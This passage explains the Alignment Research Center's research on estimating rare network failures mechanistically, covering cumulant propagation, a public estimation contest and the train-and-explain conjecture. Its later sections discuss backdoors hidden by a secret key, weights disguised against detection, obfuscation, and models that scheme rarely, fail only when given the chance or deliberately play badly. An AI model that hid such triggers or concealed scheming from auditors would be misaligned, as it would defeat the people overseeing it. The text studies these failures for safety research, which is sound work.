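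Although the guarantee averages over networks, the estimator must produce an estimate for the particular network it receives. Physicists call an average over inputs for one fixed network quenched, and an average over networks annealed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tries to estimate the quenched average. The annealed average would be useless in its setting because the last layer's weights are as likely to be positive as negative, which makes the average output over all networks exactly zero, regardless of any single network's average.

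Markov's inequality turns the average into a statement about one deployed network. It holds that a quantity that is never negative reaches $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$. Squared error is never negative, so writing $V$ for the average output variance,

$$\Pr_{\theta\sim P}\left[\,|G(\theta,\varepsilon)-\mu(\theta)| \ge \varepsilon\sqrt{kV}\,\right] \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

With $k = 100$, the error is below $10\,\varepsilon\sqrt{V}$ for at least 99 per cent of seeds. If $V = 1$ and the estimator can run for as long as 10,000 forward passes take, so that $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is below 0.1 for those seeds. For all but one seed in a million, the guarantee is only that the error is below 10, which is useless for outputs of ordinary size.

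An auditor who doubts a sampling estimate for one network can draw more inputs and become more confident about that network, because the estimate's randomness comes from the inputs drawn. If an estimator that makes no random choices is wrong about a network, rerunning it gives the same wrong answer.

The probability in Markov's inequality also refers to a fresh draw of the seed. A developer who trains 20 networks and deploys one has to allow for failure on any of the 20, which raises the bound from $1/k$ to $20/k$. Choosing the network with the lowest estimated risk is particularly unwise, because it tends to favor networks whose risk the estimator has underestimated.

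### Half-spaces, clauses and permanents

ARC began with problems that involve no training. In the first, the estimator receives $k$ random directions in $n$-dimensional space and estimates the probability that a further random vector $x$ has a non-negative dot product with all of them. Each direction defines a half-space, the set of points on one side of a plane through the origin, so this probability is the share of space where all $k$ half-spaces overlap. It is also the probability that every output of a one-layer ReLU network is active.

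The probability averages $2^{-k}$ over random directions, by the same argument that gave $(7/8)^m$. For two directions the average is 1/4, but the probability is 1/3 if the directions are 60 degrees apart and 1/6 if they are 120 degrees apart. An estimator is therefore much more accurate if it reads the directions.

The Alignment Research Center's algorithm processes the half-spaces one at a time. It starts with the constant function 1, multiplies it by the function that is 1 inside the first half-space and 0 outside, and replaces the product with the closest polynomial of degree at most $d$. It repeats this step for each remaining half-space, multiplying the latest polynomial by that half-space's function. The estimate is the exact average of the final polynomial. The degree $d$ is the largest whole number with $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$, so in 100 dimensions, a budget of $1/\varepsilon^2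 = 10^6$ samples allows degree three.

Most of the difficulty was in doing this fast enough. Fitting each polynomial by ordinary regression takes time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, far more than sampling. Using Hermite polynomials, which suit normally distributed inputs, reduced the time to about $k(\log 1/\varepsilon)^2/\varepsilon^2$. In his talk, Hilton reported that the method did better than sampling in both theory and experiment. The experiment counted one polynomial term as equal to one sample, but a term takes more computation. The experiment does show that the method's error falls faster as the budget grows.

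The same approach applies to random $k$-CNFs, which have $k$ literals in each clause instead of three, and to the permanents of random $n \times n$ matrices whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$. There are $n!$ ways to choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, and the permanent is the sum of the products of the entries chosen each way. Dividing it by $n!$ gives the average product.

Matrix permanents show how much a guarantee can depend on its reference class. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is the sum of $n!$ products, each using one entry from every row and column. If the entries are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, any two of these products are uncorrelated, so the mean square of their average is $1/n!$. A 10-by-10 matrix has 3,628,800 products, so always guessing zero for their average has a mean squared error of about $2.8\times10^{-7}$. Sampling products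 and averaging them takes about 3.6 million samples to do as well. For the matrix whose entries are all $+1$, the average product is 1, so guessing zero gives the largest possible error for that guess. This matrix barely affects the mean squared error because a random draw produces it with probability $2^{-100}$.

A better estimator computes as many products as its compute limit allows, adds them up, and counts the rest as zero. ARC considers this mechanistic because it does not rely on unseen cases resembling the seen ones. In ARC's example, an estimator runs a function of $n$ bits on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. If the function's structure gives no reason to expect 1 on the other inputs, it should give $100/2^n$ as the function's mean, whereas a sampler would give 1.

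Results like these do not transfer easily to other distributions. The half-space algorithm assumes directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. ARC believes it can also handle one family of lopsided distributions, but it has no general method for directions drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution, and none for directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Cumulant propagation

For random networks with several layers, ARC uses cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of three quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it can reveal a dependence that doesn't appear in any pair. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent coin flips worth $+1$ or $-1$, and $Z = XY$, then all three have mean 0 and every pair is uncorrelated.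 But $XYZ$ is always 1, so their third-order cumulant is 1.

In general, cumulants are the numbers $\kappa$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1\cdots X_k]=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa\left(X_s : s\in S\right),$$

where the sum runs over all ways $\pi$ of dividing $1,\dots,k$ into groups. For two quantities this is the familiar $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y] + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$. A normal distribution has no cumulants above the second order. A short list of cumulants therefore describes a distribution as a bell curve plus corrections.

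Cumulant propagation computes such a list for each layer from the previous layer's list, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks cumulants up to some order $K$ and returns the mean of each output. The networks are multilayer perceptrons with $n$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, and $n$ outputs. Their weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables.

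With $K=1$ it keeps a mean $\mu_j$ for every unit and a single shared variance $\bar\sigma^2$. The inputs start with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying by a layer's weights $W$ gives unit $i$ of the next layer

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\,\mu_j, \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \bar\sigma^2\sum_j W_{ij}^2.$$

Next comes the ReLU. The algorithm treats the unit's value as normal, in which case its mean after the ReLU is

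$$\mu_i\,\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)+\sigma_i\,\varphi(\mu_i/\sigma_i),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to the left of a point under it. A similar formula gives the variance, and the algorithm averages the variances of all the units to get the new $\bar\sigma^2$.

In the first layer, the means are 0 and the variances are close to 2, because each unit's variance is the sum of the squares of its $n$ weights, and these squares average $2/n$. After the ReLU, each unit has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. The second layer combines those means with weights that differ from unit to unit, so its units have means that are typically around 0.8 in size and can be positive or negative. From here on, the estimate depends on the particular network. The algorithm repeats the two steps until it reaches the outputs.

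The answer is exact for a network with one hidden layer, because a weighted sum of normal inputs is normal. From the second layer on, each unit sums values that are neither normal nor independent, so the normal distribution is only an approximation.

Setting $K=2$ adds the covariance of every pair of units. Multiplying by the weights turns the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^\top$. At the ReLU, the algorithm multiplies the covariance of units $i$ and $j$ by $c_i c_j$, where $c_i$ is the probability that unit $i$ is active. This approximation drops terms with higher powers of the covariance, which have little effect because the covariance of two different units is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A unit's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so using the same approximation for variances would leave an error that remains however wide the network is. The algorithm therefore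 computes variances separately, and for odd $K$ it also keeps one summary number from the next order up. When ARC's researchers removed both refinements, the error no longer fell with width.

Higher-order cumulants soon require a lot of computation. At width 256, the third-order cumulants fill a table with 16.8 million entries. Compressing the table cuts the running time by a factor of about $n$ without changing the answer. The algorithm's theoretical advantage over sampling comes from this step.

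### What ARC proved and measured

The main theorems in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* cover networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions. One forward pass through a network of width $n$ takes about $n^2$ operations, so sampling needs time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$. The basic algorithm takes time of the same order. The compressed version takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$ if $\varepsilon^2$ is no larger than about $1/n^2$. For networks a thousand units wide, this would be a thousandfold saving, ignoring constant factors, which grow with depth and are not specified in the theorem.

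The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 units wide and reference values computed from $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the compressed versions had around 1,000 times lower mean squared error than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight layers, they were less accurate than sampling once $K$ reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse.

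ARC's researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output variance, is at most $c_K(L/n)^K$, where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. Sampling error does not grow with depth. They believe the error of a sample-free method could also stay constant with depth, but they have not found such a method.

They also tested rare events by taking networks with four hidden layers, replacing the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimating how often each output is 1. With $K=3$, the algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. A sampler with that budget does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm still had a relative error under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower, around two in a million, and it beat every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower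 than 1 in 5,700.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an estimator can use a network's weights to estimate tail probabilities. The test measures relative error, which the matching sampling bound does not control for rare events. But the rare event here is an ordinary unit reaching an unusually high value because many small random weights combine. A bell curve with corrections suits that kind of tail. The test did not include networks that fail only when a particular cue appears, and their tails would have a different shape.

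### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Depth was the obvious weakness, and ARC invited outsiders to work on it through a contest run with the platform AIcrowd. Contestants receive random ReLU networks and must estimate the average value of each unit in the last layer within a fixed amount of arithmetic. They may use sampling, but *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best algorithms will not. It promises at least $100,000 in prizes for the rounds after the warm-up.

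The networks have changed from round to round. The sizes for the last two rounds come from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

| Networks | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's four-layer experiment | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

If the conjectured error bound is right, Phase 1 was very unfavourable to cumulant propagation. With $K=3$, raising the ratio from 1/64 to Phase 1's 1/8 multiplies the bound by 512. Phase 2 returns to 1/64, the ratio at which ARC's algorithm comfortably beat sampling. In both phases the budget allows roughly 65,000 forward passes, so a sampler can reduce its squared error to about 1/65,000 of the output variance. An algorithm that draws no samples has to achieve a lower error than that.

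The contest has not yet settled whether mechanistic methods win. Phase 1 is over, but most of its strong entries remain unexplained. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, cites an entrant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than his own, and that nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. The survey attributes this to the score prize, which gives contestants good reason not to share their methods. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, so it has no final result yet.

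Any guarantee averaged over seeds has to be tested on fresh seeds, because good results on networks the designer has already seen are weak evidence about the average over new ones. This problem came up in the scoring of Phase 1, where the organisers evaluated every entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner noticed that one entry used exactly the same amount of arithmetic on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, and suspected that its designer had fitted it to the public set.

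### Recurrent networks

The Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than multilayer perceptrons because recurrent networks reuse their weights. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, feeding its internal state back in, while each layer of a multilayer perceptron has its own weights.

Cumulant propagation benefits from each layer's weights being drawn independently. The activations reaching a layer depend on earlier weights, so the layer's own random weights tend to scramble any pattern in them. A recurrent network reuses the same weights at every step, so the state already depends on the weights that act on it. If those weights happen to amplify a direction, they do so at every step, and small dependences can build up. Running for many steps also makes the network very deep, and the existing algorithm does badly on very deep networks.

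Recurrent networks are also Turing-complete, meaning that with enough steps they can carry out any computation a computer can. Random weights will occasionally encode a program that does something organised, which ARC considers far more likely than in a random perceptron. This makes the average-case guarantee much harder to meet. If a random draw produces a particular program with probability $q$, the estimator's squared error on that program can be at most $1/q$ times the average, because a larger error would by itself raise the average above its stated value. A program that takes 20 bits to specify appears about once in a million draws, so the estimator's error on it can exceed the typical error by a factor of at most about 1,000. With enough running time, the estimator must become accurate for every short program. ARC accepts this consequence for random Turing machines, the standard mathematical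 model of a computer, and suspects that such an estimator would have to search systematically for structure by itself.

### Trained networks

Trained networks belong to a different reference class from random ones, because training selects weights that produce a low error on the training data, much as someone planting a secret solution in a formula selects clauses that the solution satisfies. The Alignment Research Center therefore judges that even an exact average over random networks would be a terrible estimate of how often a trained network fails.

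Part of the error comes from the cumulants that the algorithm drops. Suppose a last layer combines 256 units into one output. The third-order cumulant of that output is a sum of 16.8 million terms, one for every ordered triple of units. With random weights, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the total is about 4,096 times the size of a typical term. If training has given the terms the same sign, the total can reach 16.8 million times the size of a typical term. High-order effects that are small enough to ignore in a random network can then dominate. For this reason, ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even on a two-layer network in which only the second layer has arbitrary or trained weights.

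Working layer by layer also discards information about how the network computed a value. ARC's example is a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function $h(x)$ and passes on the result together with $x$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, so the network always outputs 1. But if $h$ looks like a coin flip, an estimator that summarises each layer separately treats the two results as independent and returns 0.5. Independent random layers are extremely unlikely to repeat a complicated computation, but training may well produce layers that perform related computations.

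*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gives a little direct evidence about partly trained networks. Its estimates vary smoothly with the weights, so ARC's researchers could use them in place of samples to train a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training by gradient descent. The researchers suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from random. Hilton gives the same reason for starting with random networks, which have no structure to find.

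The natural remedy would be to take the reference class to be the networks that the training algorithm $T$ really produces. The code for $T$ and the distribution of seeds define this class completely. But nobody has a usable formula for the distribution of weights after gradient descent, as they do for independent normal weights. The average tail probability over the class is

$$\bar p=\Pr_{s,\;x\sim D}\left[\,C(M_{T(s)}(x))=1\,\right],$$

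which is the tail probability of a larger program that first trains a network and then runs it. Estimating it by brute force would take a complete training run for every seed, and each of the resulting networks would fail too rarely to show it.

Even an exact value of $\bar p$ could be misleading. Markov's inequality gives some reassurance, since at most one seed in 100 can produce a network with a tail probability of $100\,\bar p$ or more. But suppose that one seed in 1,000 produces a network with $p = 10^{-6}$, and all the others produce networks that never fail. Then $\bar p = 10^{-9}$, which is a thousand times too low for the dangerous networks and too high for the rest. If an auditor can't easily tell from the finished weights whether a network is one of the dangerous ones, they need to know what happened in its particular training run.

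## Building the estimate alongside training from the transcript

A transcript, the full record of a training run, shows how training arrived at the weights, so an estimator could use it to determine which reference class a network belongs to. The finished weights may not reveal, for example, whether training drew a formula at random or selected it for having many solutions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued in 2024 that because training made the selection, this information was available at some point to a process that used no more compute than training. ARC hopes to collect the information by running a second process alongside training. This process would start with the estimate for a random network and revise that estimate as training puts new information into the weights.

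An estimate is competitive with the training process if it uses all the information that went into producing the weights. This standard is weaker than accuracy. If training drew a formula with 100 variables and 600 clauses at random and never tried to solve it, then $(7/8)^{600}$ is a competitive estimate, even though the true probability is zero for nearly every such formula.

The argument has a gap. The information may have been available during training, but turning it into a probability could still take a lot of computation. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's error, on a batch of examples. It doesn't calculate how often the network fails on inputs outside the batch. The second process would have to calculate that itself, and the argument puts no limit on how much computation this would take.

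In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director Paul Christiano treats this as the riskier of two bets. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. His optimism comes from the history of mathematics, where people found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, and he hopes it could also find the explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search.

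### The train-and-explain statement

ARC gives a precise form of this idea in *Competing with sampling*, as the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. It gives the network two inputs, a context $c$ and an input $x$, and the estimator has to find the average output over $x$ for a randomly drawn context. (With no context, the explanation could just state the answer.) Here $M$ is the architecture, meaning the network's layout without its weights, and it includes the catastrophe detector. The order of the quantifiers is

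$$\forall M\;\;\exists\, G_M\;\;\forall\, T\;\;\exists\, E\;\;\forall\,\varepsilon>0,$$

and the estimator $G_M$ and explaining algorithm $E$ must satisfy the conditions below, where $\theta=T(s)$ stands for the weights, $\pi=E(s)$ for the explanation, and $\mu(\theta,c)$ for the average of $M_\theta(c,x)$ over $x$:

$$\mathrm{Time}(E)\le O(\mathrm{Time}(T)),\qquad \mathrm{Time}(G_M)\le O\!\left(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2\right),$$

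$$\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\!\left[\left(\mu(\theta,c)-G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s,c}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

Finally, $G_M$ must be mechanistic.

Each architecture has a single estimator, fixed before anyone chooses the training algorithm, so nobody can tailor it to a dataset or a training method. Its only information about a particular run comes from the weights $T(s)$ and the explanation $E(s)$.

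The claim is stronger than it looks because it covers every architecture. Suppose an importance sampler gives unbiased estimates for a family of networks. The sampler is itself a computation that takes weights and random bits as inputs, so it counts as an architecture, and its average output is the quantity being estimated. The principle then implies that some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as the sampler with the same amount of compute. ARC's researchers regard this argument as almost complete, but it still requires a single estimator that works for every number of samples.

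The training algorithm $T$ can be any procedure that turns a seed into weights, and a fixed dataset counts as part of it. The statement covers all training algorithms, including one designed to hide a failure.

The explaining algorithm $E$ is chosen after $T$, so it may be different for each training algorithm. Its only input is the seed, but it can reconstruct the transcript because it may contain the code for $T$ and has time to run it. The statement guarantees that a suitable $E$ exists for each $T$, but doesn't provide the method a developer would need to find it.

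ARC's basic version of the principle limits the explanation to a constant times the size of the weights. The practical reason is that ARC wants to train the explanation alongside the network and update both equally quickly. The other reason is ARC's conviction that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size. The train-and-explain version does not repeat the limit, but the estimator's running time still limits how much of the explanation it can read.

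Because the tolerance $\varepsilon$ comes last, the same explanation must work at every level of precision. The estimator gets a more accurate answer by running longer.

The error bound averages over seeds and contexts, so an estimator can satisfy it and still do badly on some training runs. The Markov bound from the previous section limits how often a large error occurs.

The conjecture requires the estimator to be mechanistic, but this requirement has no formal definition. Without it, an ordinary sampler could meet all the other requirements without using the explanation. ARC wants a mechanistic estimator because it expects that one that matches sampling on all networks will do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The conjecture does not include this expectation, so proving the conjecture would not establish it.

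The basic version is the extreme case in which $T$ and $E$ both have unlimited computing power. $T$ can then find the worst possible weights, and $E$ can find the most helpful explanation of them. ARC expects that for any constraint on $T$'s computing resources, including memory, some $E$ under the same constraint can find an adequate explanation.

### What happens to a hidden key

An algorithm given only the weights cannot reliably estimate a failure that cryptography conceals. The train-and-explain setting removes this difficulty if training generated the secret. Suppose the seed consists of a bit $b$, a 40-bit string $k$, and random bits for everything else. $T$ trains a network that never fails. If $b=1$, $T$ then adds a check that makes the network fail whenever a 40-bit field in the input equals $k$, and disguises the weights so that no efficient test can detect the check.

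The explaining algorithm reads $b$ and $k$ from the seed and copies them into the explanation, which takes 41 bits. If $D$ fills the field at random, the estimator uses the explanation to return 0 when $b=0$ and $2^{-40}$ when $b=1$. Both answers are exact, which is more precision than the error bound requires.

The earlier impossibility argument used the estimator as a test that anyone with the weights could run. Here, the estimator also requires the explanation. Pairing the weights with their explanations makes the two families distinguishable, even though the weights alone still look alike.

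The same applies when the trigger is a valid digital signature. If training generates the key pair, the signing key appears in the transcript, so $E$ can pass it to the estimator. When valid signatures are rare in the input distribution, the estimator may only need to know that they trigger a failure. But if someone with the signing key signs some of the inputs, the estimator needs the key too, because it couldn't otherwise produce typical inputs. If someone generated the keys before training and supplied only the public one, the transcript doesn't contain the signing key, so $E$ can't pass it on.

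A transcript helps much less with the other barrier, NP-hardness. Suppose $T$ draws a formula at random and writes it into the weights without solving it. If nobody can efficiently tell whether the formula has a solution, the transcript won't help, because $T$ never computed the answer. The best available estimate is then an average over similar formulas. The statement allows for this, because its error bound does not require the error to be small relative to $p$.

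The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries that a model's weights could be scrambled using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that most cryptographers believe is possible. ARC therefore believes that any method robust against an adversary with this technique has to monitor training. It describes the technique as hiding everything about a program except its inputs and outputs. The standard definition is weaker and requires only that two programs of equal size with identical behaviour become indistinguishable after scrambling.

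### A search for an unlucky network

The estimator cannot always check what the explaining algorithm reports. ARC's example is a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights until it finds one whose average output is, by chance, much higher than you would expect from its structure. An observer of the search knows this happened but has no short way to prove it.

Suppose each setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function that returns 0 or 1 on each of $2^{20}$ inputs. The average output of one such function is 0.5, give or take 0.0005. If training selects the function with the highest average out of a million, that average will typically be about 0.5024. An estimator that treats the selected function as an ordinary random one will return 0.5, which is too low by about 0.0024. Sampling about 44,000 inputs gives a typical error of the same size, and more samples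 reduce it.

The explanation can correct this in a few words by stating that the function is the best of a million. The estimator can then answer 0.5024, which reduces its typical error to about 0.0001. But the function looks completely random, so the estimator could check this statement only by repeating the search or running the function on enough inputs to detect the difference, which is the work the explanation was supposed to save.

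ARC accepts explanations that the estimator can't verify. It wants accuracy on average over the randomness of training, and a solution to the train-and-explain problem already guarantees this when the right explaining algorithm produces the explanation. Requiring proof would also rule out true and useful claims, such as the claim that a brute-force search selected the weights. ARC applies the same reasoning to its basic version, where explanations have no known origin, so an explanation there may also include the claim that an all-knowing adversary selected the weights.

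A version with verifiable explanations would need more computation. The best of $k$ random candidates typically lies about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard deviations above the mean, so selection multiplies the squared error by about $2\ln k$. An adversary who can choose any setting of $|\theta|$ bits has $k=2^{|\theta|}$ candidates, which makes the factor about $1.4\,|\theta|$. ARC therefore says that the estimator would need to run $|\theta|$ times as long. For a network described by a trillion bits, it would need a trillion times as much computation, which ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to provide.

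The guarantee therefore applies only when the explanation comes from running a particular explaining algorithm faithfully on the true seed, so it does not cover an estimate based on some other string that a developer supplies as an explanation.

### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network keeps most of the network random. The network takes $n_0$ independent normal inputs and has one very wide hidden layer of $n_1$ units and a single output. The first layer's weights $W$ are random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts weights using small random batches of data, trains the second layer's weights $v$ to match a target function.

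ARC divides the task into two problems. First, the estimator must match sampling for every possible $v$, on average over random first layers, using an explanation. Second, an explaining algorithm must produce that explanation from the full SGD transcript, in time proportional to the transcript's length.

Training can make the high-order cumulants large, so cumulant propagation, which drops them, isn't suitable. ARC instead looks at the value just before the final activation function,

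$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}v_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the hidden layer's activation function and $w_i$ holds the weights into hidden unit $i$. If the estimator knows the cumulants of $f(x)$ over random inputs, it can work out the average output. A polynomial of high degree approximates $f$ well, and ARC writes it in terms of Hermite polynomials. The coefficients of degree $d$ fill a $d$-dimensional array, or tensor, with $n_0^d$ entries.

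These tensors determine the cumulants. The simplest case to show is a polynomial with terms of degree two only, $f(x)=x^\top Ax-\mathrm{tr}(A)$ for a symmetric matrix $A$. Its cumulant of order $r\ge2$ is

$$\kappa_r=2^{r-1}(r-1)!\;\mathrm{tr}(A^r),\qquad \mathrm{tr}(A^r)=\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_r}A_{i_1i_2}A_{i_2i_3}\cdots A_{i_ri_1}.$$

The sum joins $r$ copies of $A$ in a ring, with each copy sharing an index with the next. With tensors of every degree, there are infinitely many ways to join them, so each cumulant becomes an infinite sum over these patterns. The estimator needs the tensors and then has to approximate this infinite sum.

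ARC gets the tensors from the explanation. It finds that the explanation has room for all the necessary ones as long as the number of samples to be matched, $1/\varepsilon^2$, is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. This requires a very wide layer. With 100 inputs, the degree-three tensor alone has a million entries, so an explanation no longer than a small multiple of $v$ could hold it only if the hidden layer had about a million units. ARC believes an algorithm could learn the tensors in parallel with SGD. This is plausible because, with a fixed first layer, the tensors depend linearly on $v$, and the explaining algorithm can calculate how much each SGD step changes them.

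For the same reason, this problem doesn't test the full claim. Anyone with the finished weights could also calculate the tensors up to a fixed degree in polynomial time, so the explanation only saves the estimator some computation. It doesn't provide information that would otherwise be infeasible to recover, as it does when there is a hidden key.

ARC has made substantial progress on approximating the infinite sum but has not solved the problem. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. If the hidden layer is only large, the estimator needs a quicker way to combine tensors and identify patterns that contribute almost nothing. A pattern contributes much only if every tensor in it can stretch some input by a large factor, so the estimator can abandon a calculation as soon as it reaches a tensor that can't. ARC's researchers also warn that many such series never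 converge, so adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse, which matters most when the computing budget is large.

Even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm will probably be complicated. But it might also be faster, since ARC designed it for the worst possible $v$ and ordinary training might produce easier ones. ARC has not yet extended the approach to deeper networks, hidden layers about as wide as the input, training in both layers, or other input distributions.

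### What it would cost

If finding the explanation takes as long as finding the weights, developers need twice as much computation. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100 per cent and considers it a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe. But the formal statement permits any constant factor, so doubling is only an example. A tenfold increase would also satisfy the statement, though few developers would accept it. These figures exclude the time needed to run the estimator itself.

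ARC is prepared to give up on a method if the compute it needs grows faster than the compute needed for training. Christiano gives the agenda about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete.

The explaining process must also run from the start of training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it for particular uses. ARC's method would have to explain why the model predicts text well, in a form general enough to explain whatever behaviour the later adjustments bring out. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, found this daunting. He also pointed out that a laboratory may have trained its base model years before ARC has a method. The laboratory might then have to train a new one from scratch, at many times the cost of the adjustments it had planned.

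### Turning structure into advice

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes how developers would convert the structure they detect during training into advice for the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. "Advice" here means the explanation $\pi$.

The conversion into advice is the least developed step. ARC's best guess is that advice should be a form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of zeros has a very short program, while a random string has none much shorter than itself. Kolmogorov complexity does not isolate structure, because a random string scores high but has no structure to explain. Sophistication, a related measure, counts only the part of the description that specifies a set in which the string looks typical. The remaining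 bits, which pick the string out of the set, look random. Finding that set amounts to finding the right reference class.

A formula with a planted solution illustrates the connection. As in the previous section, the formula has 100 variables and 600 clauses, and describing a random clause takes about 20.3 bits. If a known assignment satisfies every clause, each clause has seven possible sign patterns instead of eight, which saves $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits, per clause and about 116 bits in total. Stating the assignment takes 100 bits, so the complete description is about 16 bits shorter than one that doesn't use the assignment. An observer who saw someone plant the assignment could supply it immediately, and the estimator could then treat the formula as typical of planted formulas.

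ARC has sketched an estimator along these lines. It calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to its length and then run it. Researchers would first develop an estimator that works on every program that is not efficiently compressible. For efficiently compressible programs, the explanation would be a compressed version, and the estimator would check that it rebuilds the original before analysing it. ARC hopes that anything that could mislead the estimator is structure, and that all structure allows compression.

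Explanations of this kind would be verifiable, but the unlucky network is a hard case for the plan. It can be described briefly as the best of a million candidates, but recovering the network from that description requires repeating the search. The network is therefore not efficiently compressible in ARC's sense, yet its average still differs from what one would expect from its structure.

ARC's more recent suggestion would also allow slow descriptions. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, so a very short program could reproduce the network, but it would have to repeat all the training. Advice might combine this program with a series of others, each longer and faster than the last. It is unclear whether an explaining process could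 find such a series in the time that training takes.

All of this remains tentative. ARC admits in its 2026 account that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on toy examples would be a serious warning sign. Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He would regard success on AlgZoo as a huge milestone. AlgZoo is a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and one of them has only 432 weights.

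### What the explanation has room for

An explanation of limited size can't include everything about a network, and Matolcsi doubts that it would include the right things. When he was at ARC, the plan was to score explanations with a loss function and have an automatic search build the best one possible within a fixed budget. He called the problem of using that budget well "capacity allocation."

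He worried that the search would waste effort trying to explain facts for which the network contains no explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data does, and the weights contain no deeper reason. A model may also use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without containing any theory that connects them. A loss function that rewards deep explanations might lead the search to rederive Newton's theory of gravity. The search could look for such explanations without limit, so it might use up its budget before finding anything relevant to safety.

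The opposite error is to accept too much without explanation. If the search can treat "the model behaves well when asked" as a basic fact about the data, it will miss a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm.

One reply is that SGD already solves the same problem. Training produces capable models even though nobody specifies which facts the model should memorise and which it should derive from general rules. An explanation trained with a suitable loss might arrive at the same division, so that something would be a basic fact in the explanation only where the model had memorised it. Deliberate deception involves reasoning inside the model, so it would not count as basic.

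Matolcsi finds this unconvincing because SGD keeps whatever improves performance. Suppose a model schemes on one input in a billion, and this adds 10 units to its loss each time. Explaining the scheming would improve predictions of the average loss by only $10^{-8}$, so a search guided by the average loss would barely favor finding that explanation. The process that builds the explanation would need to cover rare scheming reliably while ignoring countless other details that affect the loss just as little, and Matolcsi sees no principle that would separate them.

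One possible answer is to work backwards from a catastrophe detector. The search would treat the model and the detector as one network, start with why the detector so rarely fires, and trace the explanation back to the relevant parts of the model. Matolcsi agreed that this might help, but said that ARC had no plan for passing the signal back through the detector.

In 2026 ARC replied more boldly that the method no longer needs capacity allocation for the model's own computation. An explanation about as large as the network should capture all the structure that training put there, without selecting any of it for a particular purpose. The explanation can leave out the many unstructured details, which the estimator handles by running for longer, as it does when it evaluates a random function on more inputs. A very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself.

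ARC also no longer treats facts about a computation as beyond explanation. It used to think that an estimator might have to accept a rule such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" without explaining it. It now expects the estimator to work out how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than playing out games would. If the program deliberately plays badly in some positions, Christiano expects the estimate of its chance of winning to fall in those positions, although the estimator would never report that the program is playing badly on purpose.

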